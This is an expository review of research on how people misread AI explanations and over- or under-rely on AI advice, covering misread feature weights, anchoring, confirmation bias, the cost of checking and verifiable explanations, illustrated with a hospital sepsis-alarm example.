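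Kliegr and colleagues suggest that a rule will seem more plausible if cases that fit it come easily to mind. A doctor who lost a patient to sepsis last week may find the rule "high lactate and fast heart rate, so high risk" more convincing than its track record warrants. Judging by ease of recall often works, because common events tend to be easier to remember, but a recent death is easy to remember even if such deaths are rare.

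This too is an inference. The nearest test is an experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues on the related idea that people favour rules containing things they recognise. They measured recognition by how central each topic was in Wikipedia's network of links, and found no clear relationship with plausibility. This may be because a topic can be central on Wikipedia but unfamiliar to the person reading the rule. Explanations that show similar past patients would make a better test, because they show the doctor memorable cases.

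### Weights mistaken for causes

Suppose the ward screen shows "oxygen mask +12". The weight is positive because patients on oxygen deteriorate more often, since staff give oxygen to people who are already struggling to breathe. It describes how the software calculates its estimate, not what oxygen does to the patient, so removing the mask would lower the estimate but might kill the patient.

No doctor would make this mistake with oxygen, because she knows what it is for, but other inputs are harder to interpret. Because exercise also raises lactate, the software may learn to give less weight to a high reading soon after physiotherapy, and show "physiotherapy −6". The doctor could conclude that physiotherapy protects against sepsis, when it is only another possible cause of the high lactate. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses cases like this, in which one measurement has two separate causes, and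 argues that people can't read Shapley values unambiguously without causal knowledge. Some inputs with negative weights are protective, but the weight alone doesn't show which ones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three claims that have appeared in published applied papers:

- an input caused the prediction;
- raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its weight;
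- one input matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

No standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions. The claim about raising an input can be wrong even as a description of how the software behaves. In the earlier example, lactate had a weight of 15 points, but a normal lactate value would have lowered the estimate by 22. A causal interpretation is sometimes legitimate, but it requires a correct account of what causes what, which the weights don't provide.

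Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% treated the weights as evidence about the world, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer. Some of these studies may have claimed only association rather than cause, but all of their claims went beyond the model. These researchers were writing for publication, so they had far more time to think than a doctor answering an alarm.

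Wang and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew the true relationships. The weights often looked right on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well, mainly because inputs were correlated. If lactate and heart rate usually rise together, two equally accurate models can give them different weights. A doctor who sees one model's weights can't tell that an equally accurate model would have put heart rate first. When equally accurate models had similar weights, those weights were more likely to match the true relationships, so the software's developers could use this similarity as a check.

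### Data scientists reading the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five of them used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so the curves are the model itself.

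The researchers asked questions designed to reveal six common problems. For instance, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as analysts sometimes do when values are missing. This made the predictions spike at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age, and only one noticed that three of the job categories were the same one under different names.

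On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38, admitted not knowing why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people who had experience with machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had understood some of what the charts showed. But they were about as confident in the explanations, and about as willing to put the model into use, as those who saw the correct charts. Roughly two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use. Few could accurately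 describe what the charts showed, despite having a tutorial.

Some participants made up causal explanations. One, who had seen the correct charts, thought the model was right to predict higher earnings for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit assets. Nothing in the chart supported that explanation, and inherited assets don't count as earnings.

Later studies give little reason to think the problem has gone away. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added interactive elements, which designers often use to encourage more careful thinking, but found that these didn't help.

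*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent follow-up. In the study, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to explore data on the Titanic's passengers, then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, and both groups were about equally confident (5.95 and 6.1 out of 7). With so few people, the gap could easily be chance, but this result offers no evidence that experience prevents misreading. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to working style, since the novices studied the charts thoroughly while the experts skimmed them for what they needed.

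These scores don't show that data scientists have improved since 2020, even though they look much better than 2.5 problems out of six. Naqvi and colleagues tested whether people could interpret the model's outputs and explanations, whereas the 2020 participants also had to notice that something was wrong with the data behind the charts.

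## Anchoring and confirmation bias

The mistakes in the previous section mostly come from what the explanation shows or leaves out. Anchoring and confirmation bias depend on what the doctor saw or believed before she read it.

In anchoring, an early value or answer pulls a later judgment toward it. This can happen whatever the person believed beforehand, even if the value carries no information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, retells Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration. Participants watched a wheel that was rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%.

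Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to notice and accept it more readily than evidence against that belief.

*Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (Haag, Stingl and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways psychologists explain anchoring. In the older account, people start from the anchor and adjust towards a plausible answer, but stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. In the newer one, people consider whether the anchor could be the answer, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Those facts stay in mind even after people reject the anchor.

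In the newer account, anchoring looks much like confirmation bias because people gather support for one answer in both cases, but the two differ in where that answer came from. An experimenter can test for anchoring by showing different starting values to doctors who hold the same beliefs, and for confirmation bias by showing the same evidence to doctors who hold different beliefs.

### One screen, several readings

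The ward screen shows a risk of 30%, with lactate +15, heart rate +8 and age −3. Suppose the doctor arrives with no opinion about the patient. She reads the 30%, thinks he looks a little too well for that, and settles on 25%. If the screen had shown 50% for the same man, she might have had the same thought and settled on 40%, which would be anchoring. The reasons on the screen may not help her, because they only explain the figure she started from.

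Suppose a colleague told her at handover that he suspected sepsis. She sees lactate +15 as proof and hardly notices anything else. Another doctor, who watched the patient come back from physiotherapy, already thinks the alarm is false. He attributes the lactate and the heart rate to exercise, and takes the −3 as a further sign that the patient is fine. The same numbers have made both doctors more confident in opposite conclusions. Either could be right, but they show confirmation bias if they accept whatever fits their belief without checking what might count against it.

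The two biases can also work together. De Brito Duarte and Campos (2024), in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that a person's own first estimate can become an anchor. If the software then agrees, confirmation bias may lead the person to accept its advice at once, and if it disagrees, the person may keep that estimate. Having users decide before they see the advice, a remedy discussed in a later section, could therefore replace one bias with another.

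### How far advice moves people

The formula for the weight of advice, the measure of reliance from the first section, is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the doctor first estimates the risk at 30%, the software estimates 50% and she settles on 40%, the weight of advice is (40 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice, 1 if she adopts it fully, and negative if she moves away from it (−0.25 if she settles on 25%). If the software also estimates 30%, the formula divides by zero, so it can't measure the effect of advice that matches her first estimate.

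A weight of 0.5 can be the best choice. Suppose the doctor and the software both typically miss the true risk by 10 points, their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The average of their estimates will typically miss by about 7 points (10/√2), so she should move halfway to the software's estimate. More generally, if *d* is the doctor's typical error and *s* is the software's, the best weight is *d*²/(*d*² + *s*²). If the software typically missed by 5 points, the best weight would be 100/125, or 0.8, and a doctor who moved halfway would have moved too little.

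This is why Collins objects to calling it anchoring bias whenever people follow AI advice. He criticises a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (covered in the section on time pressure), in which the researchers told participants the AI was 85% accurate, though its accuracy in the main task was much lower. Following the AI's advice was reasonable given what participants had been told. Collins thinks the more common problem is that people depart too far from good advice. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

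To show bias, researchers need a standard for how much weight the early value deserved. A number from a rigged wheel deserves none. The right weight for useful advice is often hard to determine, but researchers can instead vary the order in which people see the same information. Once people have seen all of it, the order shouldn't affect what they believe.

### First impressions of the software

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 110 students used software that recognised activities in cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The software was good at recognising some things, including carrots, and bad at others, including pineapples. About half the students began with four rules involving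 things it recognised well, and the rest began with four involving things it recognised badly. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the relevant parts of each video, what the software had detected there and how confident it was.

Students who saw the software's strengths first got significantly more of the rules wrong, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to students relying too much on the software. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but later underrated its accuracy on what it recognised well.

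The explanations made no significant difference to either result. They made students more confident that they could predict the software's output, but students with explanations predicted it correctly 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those without. Guessing would have given 50%.

The underrating is better evidence of bias than the mistakes are. A student who has just seen the software do well on four rules has some reason to trust it on the next, so part of the overreliance may have been sensible learning from a misleading start. By the end, however, the students' opinions of the software still differed, even though they had all worked through the same rules. They hadn't all seen exactly the same results, because they chose their own searches. Psychologists also call this a primacy effect. "Anchoring" is a loose term for it, because the early information was an impression rather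 than a value.

Two doctors on the ward could see the same numbers of true and false alarms over a year, and one could still trust the software less because she saw many false alarms in her first week.

### What people learn from explanations

Beliefs can also affect which lessons people keep from an explanation once they no longer see it. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) compared people who saw only an AI's predictions with people who also saw feature attributions. In the first of two studies, 607 lay participants read ten facts about each borrower's character and background, then decided whether to invest with that borrower. They made ten decisions alone and twenty with the AI, then judged the first ten borrowers again without it.

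At first, participants gave the most weight to how agreeable a borrower was. The explanations showed that agreeableness hardly affected the AI's predictions, while patience counted in a borrower's favour and competitiveness counted against. While participants could see the explanations, they relied less on agreeableness and more on the other two traits. When they no longer had the AI, they kept giving extra weight to patience and competitiveness, which they had already thought relevant, but went back to relying on agreeableness. Participants who saw only predictions showed no significant lasting change.

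The explanations also made decisions worse. Participants who saw explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions, and a similar gap remained after the AI was removed. Much of the difference came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, participants with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those without. The participants with explanations gave too much importance to one negative weight that the prediction already took into account.

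The second study tested confirmation bias more directly, with 153 German property professionals. They first stated how much they believed an apartment's city, a balcony, and the local share of Green Party voters each raised or lowered the price per square metre. They then priced eight apartments, with or without help, and stated these beliefs again. Those who saw SHAP weights changed their beliefs by an average of 299 euros, compared with about 165 euros for the others.

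The researchers estimated how strongly the explanations influenced these beliefs, on a scale where 1 meant adopting the explanation outright. The influence was 0.30 when the explanation contradicted the direction of the expert's belief and 0.47 when it agreed. For beliefs held with high confidence, the figures were 0.15 and 0.45.

Bauer and colleagues count this as bias because a rational person wouldn't give evidence more weight just for agreeing with her. This standard may be a little strict, since an expert has some reason to doubt software that contradicts what she knows well, as a doctor would if it implied that oxygen was harming her patient. But the lay participants, who had no such expertise, showed a similar pattern.

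The professionals also applied what they had learned in a place where it might not apply. In Frankfurt and Cologne, where the earlier apartments were, the weights had linked Green voters with higher prices. The professionals then priced a final apartment, without help, in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different market.

| Average estimate for Chemnitz (euros per square metre) | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
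|---|---|---|
| No help earlier | 4,752 | 5,231 |
| Had seen predictions | 5,141 | 4,600 |
| Had seen predictions and explanations | 3,140 | 6,092 |

The differences for districts with many Green voters were only marginally significant, and people who had seen explanations did not make significantly less accurate estimates. Still, a doctor could generalize in the same way, with worse results. If she learned from the ward alarm to fear high lactate with a fast heart rate, she might apply that lesson in the day-surgery unit, where the same signs meant a risk of 4% rather than 30% in the earlier example.

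### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

False confirmation occurs when a person makes a mistake and mistaken AI advice supports it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2025) studied this in 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. An overestimate can lead to a molecular test on a sample with too few tumour cells, which may give a false negative result.

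The experts judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI also showed its clearest example of a tumour cell and of a normal cell, and could mark the cells it had detected with coloured dots. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues then examined cases in which an expert's estimates were off by more than five percentage points both times. They compared cases where the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, and wrong in the same direction, with cases where it was further away.

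| | AI close to the expert's error (78 cases) | AI further away (139 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Influence of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average relative weight on the AI | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The first two rows come from statistical models of the final estimate, and they suggest that experts relied on the AI much more when it shared their error. They may exaggerate the difference, because when two estimates are close together, it is hard to separate their effects on the final one. The third row, a measure much like the weight of advice, shows a gap of only 0.06, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Everyone saw the AI's explanations, so the study can't show whether they added to the effect.

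It is also reasonable for a doctor to feel more confident when the AI agrees with her, but how much more depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose she and the software each misjudge 20 patients in 100 on a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both misjudge 4 patients and both judge 64 correctly, so when they agree, they will be wrong only 6% of the time. But if they tend to find the same patients difficult, they might both misjudge 12 and both judge 72 correctly. They would then be wrong 14% of the time when they agree, which is not much better than the doctor's 20% alone. The doctor can't tell from the screen how much their mistakes overlap.

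Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors.

For half of the pathology images, the experts had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. They relied more on the AI under this pressure, giving it an average relative weight of 0.55, compared with 0.49 without the countdown. The researchers had expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that it weakened the bias. For each extra point of difference between the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate, the expert's final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it.

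That drop doesn't require any change in confirmation bias. Someone who always moves 35% of the way towards advice will finish with 65% of the original distance left, and someone who always moves 44% will have 56% left. The experts may simply have moved closer to all of the AI's advice when they were hurried, whether or not it agreed with them. Rosbach and colleagues themselves suggest that automation bias may have taken over. (The section on time pressure returns to this question with a 2026 pathology study.)

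### Can explanations reduce these biases?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* that well-chosen explanations can reduce both biases by prompting users to consider alternatives. They propose showing feature attributions for several diagnoses side by side to reduce anchoring. The doctor on the ward would then see that high lactate supports sepsis but also fits a recent seizure. They also suggest using counterfactuals to support a premortem, in which the doctor imagines that her diagnosis has turned out to be wrong and works out why.

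To counter confirmation bias, the proposed screen would show the findings before the software's conclusion, so that the doctor reasons from the evidence to a diagnosis instead of looking for evidence to fit one. It would also show how common each diagnosis is, to encourage the doctor to consider more likely alternatives.

The evidence for these designs is thin. Wang and colleagues built them for an intensive-care model and watched 14 clinicians think aloud while using them on one or two cases each. They saw clinicians look for alternative hypotheses, as the designs were meant to encourage. But they had no comparison group, didn't measure whether bias fell, and left the problem of mistaken predictions and explanations for later work.

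Haag and colleagues asked 390 people to estimate fair prices for used cars. Seeing the asking price raised the average estimate from 9,419 to 10,925 euros. Seeing an advertisement for a 60,000-euro garage instead raised it to 10,419 euros. A chart of SHAP weights did not significantly reduce either effect.

Some participants also saw a green, yellow or red light that rated the asking price as fair, moderate or unfair. Haag and colleagues conclude that the light reduced anchoring on unfair prices. However, their conclusion relies on comparing its effect on unfairly priced cars with its effect on fairly priced ones, where it moved people about 1,900 euros closer to the asking price. Their figures imply that for the unfairly priced cars, people with the light finished only about 460 euros further from the asking price than people with no help, which could easily be due to chance.

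The chart explained a single predicted price, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted users to compare explanations for competing answers. The car experiment is therefore evidence against relying on ordinary feature attributions to reduce anchoring, but it did not test the more ambitious designs. Later research has not shown that those designs work either. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites work suggesting that explanations can strengthen anchoring and reinforce existing beliefs.

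Explanations that use examples may work better than those that use feature weights. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, who found anchoring when people used charts of feature weights but not when they used examples. The examples helped people check whether the prediction was right. This fits the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people caught more of the AI's mistakes with pictures of similar plates than with lists of ingredients.

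However, the usual method of choosing examples retrieves only past patients with the same label, which could strengthen a mistaken belief that the patient has sepsis. Wang and colleagues suggest showing typical cases for each possible outcome, so she would also see patients with similar readings who turned out to be fine.

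## Overreliance, and whether it is a bias

Suppose the alarm on the ward is false. The man's lactate is high because he has just come back from physiotherapy, but the doctor accepts the alarm and starts treating him for sepsis. She may have anchored on the 30%, or noticed only what fitted a colleague's suspicion. But an observer can see only that she accepted wrong advice, which people also do for sensible reasons.

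### Four descriptions of one act

Overreliance (following wrong advice) is an outcome, so a hospital can count it without knowing what the doctor was thinking.

Automation bias is a tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong cue, as the doctor does here, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because no cue pointed to it. For example, another patient might deteriorate without setting off the alarm, and the doctor might not check on him because the alarm is silent. Explanations can't help her in that case, because the system gives none when there is no alarm.

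Complacency means checking a system less than its record and the risks warrant, often after it has worked well for a long time. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, but it describes how someone monitors a system over weeks or months rather than how they respond to a single cue.

Justified deference means following advice because it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment. Some of that advice will still turn out to be wrong.

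| Description | What would make it true of the doctor |
|---|---|
| Overreliance | The alarm was false and she followed it |
| Automation bias | She let the alarm stand in for reading the chart, which recorded the physiotherapy |
| Complacency | After months of true alarms, she had stopped checking them |
| Justified deference | The software judges such patients better than she does, and she had no quick way to tell which alarms were false |

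Her treatment order looks the same in every row, so we can't tell which row applies without knowing what she knew about the software and what she could have checked in two minutes.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) distinguish two ways to grade reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows whichever can be expected to do better, their own judgment or the AI's. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard because outcomes depend partly on luck. Two loan applicants with identical records will get the same prediction, but if one repays and the other defaults, trusting the AI is appropriate for only one of them under the outcome standard.

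The same behaviour can fail one standard completely and meet the other. Suppose the software judges 90 patients in 100 correctly, while the doctor, with two minutes for each, would judge 80 correctly on her own. If she can't tell which of the software's judgments are wrong, her best policy is to follow them all. She will then follow all ten wrong ones, an overreliance rate of 100%, and still make half as many mistakes as she would alone. She could do better only by recognising some of the ten, and explanations are supposed to help her do that.

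### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was more accurate on its own than the people were, with or without its advice. With such an AI, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise their scores, even an explanation that contains no useful information.

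Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether 50 reviews of beer or of books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person. Participants earned a bonus for high scores, and on the reviews they couldn't earn it by accepting every AI answer.

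On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, which was also higher than the AI's own score. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer accepted more of its advice, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The average scores didn't show this change. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, each point of accuracy gained on its right answers makes up for about five points lost on its wrong ones (84/16 = 5.25). An explanation can therefore leave the overall score unchanged while people catch far fewer mistakes. On the ward, the gains would not be worth the losses if the software's mistakes were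 the ones that killed patients.

The book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every question whether they had been right, and one reported giving up on the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers.

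The researchers also tried showing reasons for the two most likely answers, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. This resembles the side-by-side explanations that Wang and colleagues proposed to counter anchoring. When people saw both sets of reasons only in unsure cases, they agreed with the AI less often in those cases but were not significantly more accurate. They may have doubted the advice without knowing the right answer.

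### The average effect of an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study compared separate groups of people and measured whether they chose correctly from set options. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much scores typically vary between participants.

| Comparison | Difference in performance | 95% interval |
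|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, for feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, for examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, for counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with the AI's advice and explanations will outscore a randomly chosen person with no help about 64% of the time. A difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with both will outscore one with only the advice about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice rather than the explanations.

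Even 0.09 may be too high. "Risk of bias" here means flaws in how researchers ran or reported a study, such as not explaining how they assigned people to groups. The four studies at high risk found an average benefit of 0.28, while the seventeen at low risk found 0.05, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Effects differed significantly between risk levels. The interval for the low-risk studies includes 0.09, so a small benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

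The differences between types of explanation were not significant (p = 0.49). Earlier experiments suggested that examples help people catch mistakes better than feature weights do. Haag's results don't support that idea, but the interval for examples is too wide to rule it out.

Haag's averages combine decisions in which the AI was right with decisions in which it was wrong, so they can't show how much overreliance there was. The pattern in Bansal and colleagues' experiment would produce a net benefit near zero, but so would explanations that nobody read.

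*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Collins cites, covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, close to Haag's 0.52, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

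What did matter was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same AI accuracy led to opposite results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

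They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the advice. The hotel reviews also show that overreliance can't be the whole problem. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored 73%, and people scored less than that because they lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

Explanations may help more when people can find out whether the AI's advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results and found that only 10 had given participants this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). When people had both, the combination did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to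 0.48) includes no benefit. No study varied only the feedback, so something else about those 10 papers may explain the difference.

If feedback is what makes explanations useful, doctors on the ward will find it hard to benefit from them. When the doctor treats a man for sepsis and he recovers, she often won't learn whether he had sepsis or would have recovered without treatment.

### Weighing the cost of checking

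People may accept wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation because they use a shortcut, treating the presence of reasons as a sign that the advice is good. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task unaided, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. The researchers argue that this was the case in most earlier experiments. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for instance, judging the listed ingredients was about as hard as judging the plate.

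Vasconcelos and colleagues used easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and hard (50 by 50) mazes to vary the effort. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to say which one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path. When the AI was wrong, this path passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

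Using four exits also dealt with a measurement problem. Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people agree with, but some of that agreement is coincidence. Someone who guesses without looking at the AI's advice will agree with half of its wrong answers on a yes-or-no question, but with only a quarter when there are four exits.

In the first study, of 340 people, those who saw only the AI's answer overrelied on it more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Adding the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes. In the second study, another 170 people got the path in words ("left, up, right, up..."), which takes much more work to follow.

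| Change | Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighting the path instead of writing it out | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighting the path instead of writing it out | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |

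These figures are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. Where the interval includes zero, it is unclear from the data whether overreliance fell.

A third, exploratory study made mistakes in the hard mazes as obvious as possible by turning the line blue once it had crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer. The study had only 15 participants, and its design was unrealistic, because software that could detect its own mistakes could avoid making them. But the result suggests that people reject advice when they can see it is wrong, which is evidence against the idea that overreliance is unavoidable.

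In a fourth study, people relied on the AI less when correct answers paid more (see the section on high stakes). The fifth measured how much 76 people valued explanations. They chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The offer that included an explanation rose or fell after each choice until they valued the two options about equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. Nineteen credits were worth about two cents, but both differences were in the direction the theory predicts.

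Some results fit the theory less well. The researchers had predicted that the highlighted path would reduce overreliance in medium mazes too. When it didn't clearly do so, they suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. They also stopped two studies early, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, because the effect seemed small. They concluded that even the long passages were easy to skim. Both explanations are plausible, but any failed prediction could be explained this way unless someone measures how much effort checking takes before the experiment.

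The maze studies show that people check more when checking is easier or pays better, but not that they check enough. A doctor might check twice as many charts once the hospital puts them on the same screen as the alarm, and still check far too few.

### Explanations that let the user check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations let a person and an AI together do better than either would alone only if the explanations help the person verify the AI's answer. A maze is the ideal case because checking a path is much quicker than finding one. A description of how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't help the person verify it, even if the description is accurate.

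They support the claim with a table of studies covering 29 tasks. In five tasks, including the mazes and two kinds of factual question, the explanation let people verify the answer, and people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. In 21 of the 24 tasks where the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, including one from a study of feature weights for sepsis treatment, people with AI did not beat whichever of the two did better alone. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

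The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable. The theory would explain Haag's finding that the type of explanation hardly matters. Highlighted text from a trusted source can let a reader verify where Albert Einstein was born, but highlights in a film review can't verify that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may praise the special effects and then call the film terrible.

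Most explanations on the ward screen are more like the film review. The doctor can't tell from "Lactate +15" whether the man will deteriorate in the next twelve hours, and she has no other way to settle that tonight, because it hasn't happened yet. An explanation could still make a partial check easier. If it included the time the lactate sample was taken, 2:40, she could see from the chart that he had been at physiotherapy shortly before.

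Explanations can also help by exposing an obvious flaw, as when software diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom works. The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, as in the false alarm about lactate. It may also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who notices may then reject the answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the answer from scratch, so she saves no time.

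On this view, faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. Suppose the software raises an alarm because a nurse ordered an unscheduled test, but a language model writes that the reason was a blood culture that had grown bacteria. The explanation is unfaithful, but the doctor can look up the culture, and if it did grow bacteria, she has good evidence of infection. Faithfulness matters more over many nights, as she learns when the software tends to go wrong.

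### Explanations that people hardly read

An explanation can't help people verify anything if they don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, but found that they had assumed participants would read them. They analyzed data from 283 people recruited online, who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. About a quarter of participants saw no explanation. The others saw the importance of each input as highlights in the student's data, as a bar chart or as text.

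People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. As a test of attention, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who got that far failed the test.

That figure exaggerates the neglect. In the test case, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and the student was the easiest of the set to judge, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. The cost account predicts this, since a second opinion that agrees with the first usually makes a mistake less likely. But it also means that when the doctor makes the same mistake as the software, she will probably spend the least time on the reasons that might have revealed it.

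Because participants answered before seeing any advice, the researchers could see when the AI had changed someone's mind. Participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 34% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly less than the 73% they would have scored by always following the AI.

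People took about four times as long to make their final choice with a text explanation as without one, but the extra reading time did not solve the problem. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The text made them much more willing to change their minds, but hardly any better at judging when they should. Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup figures statistically, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

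### When checking is worth it

The cost account implies a simple rule, which leaves out a good deal but shows what a careful doctor would have to estimate. She should check the advice when

chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × loss if the mistake goes through > cost of checking

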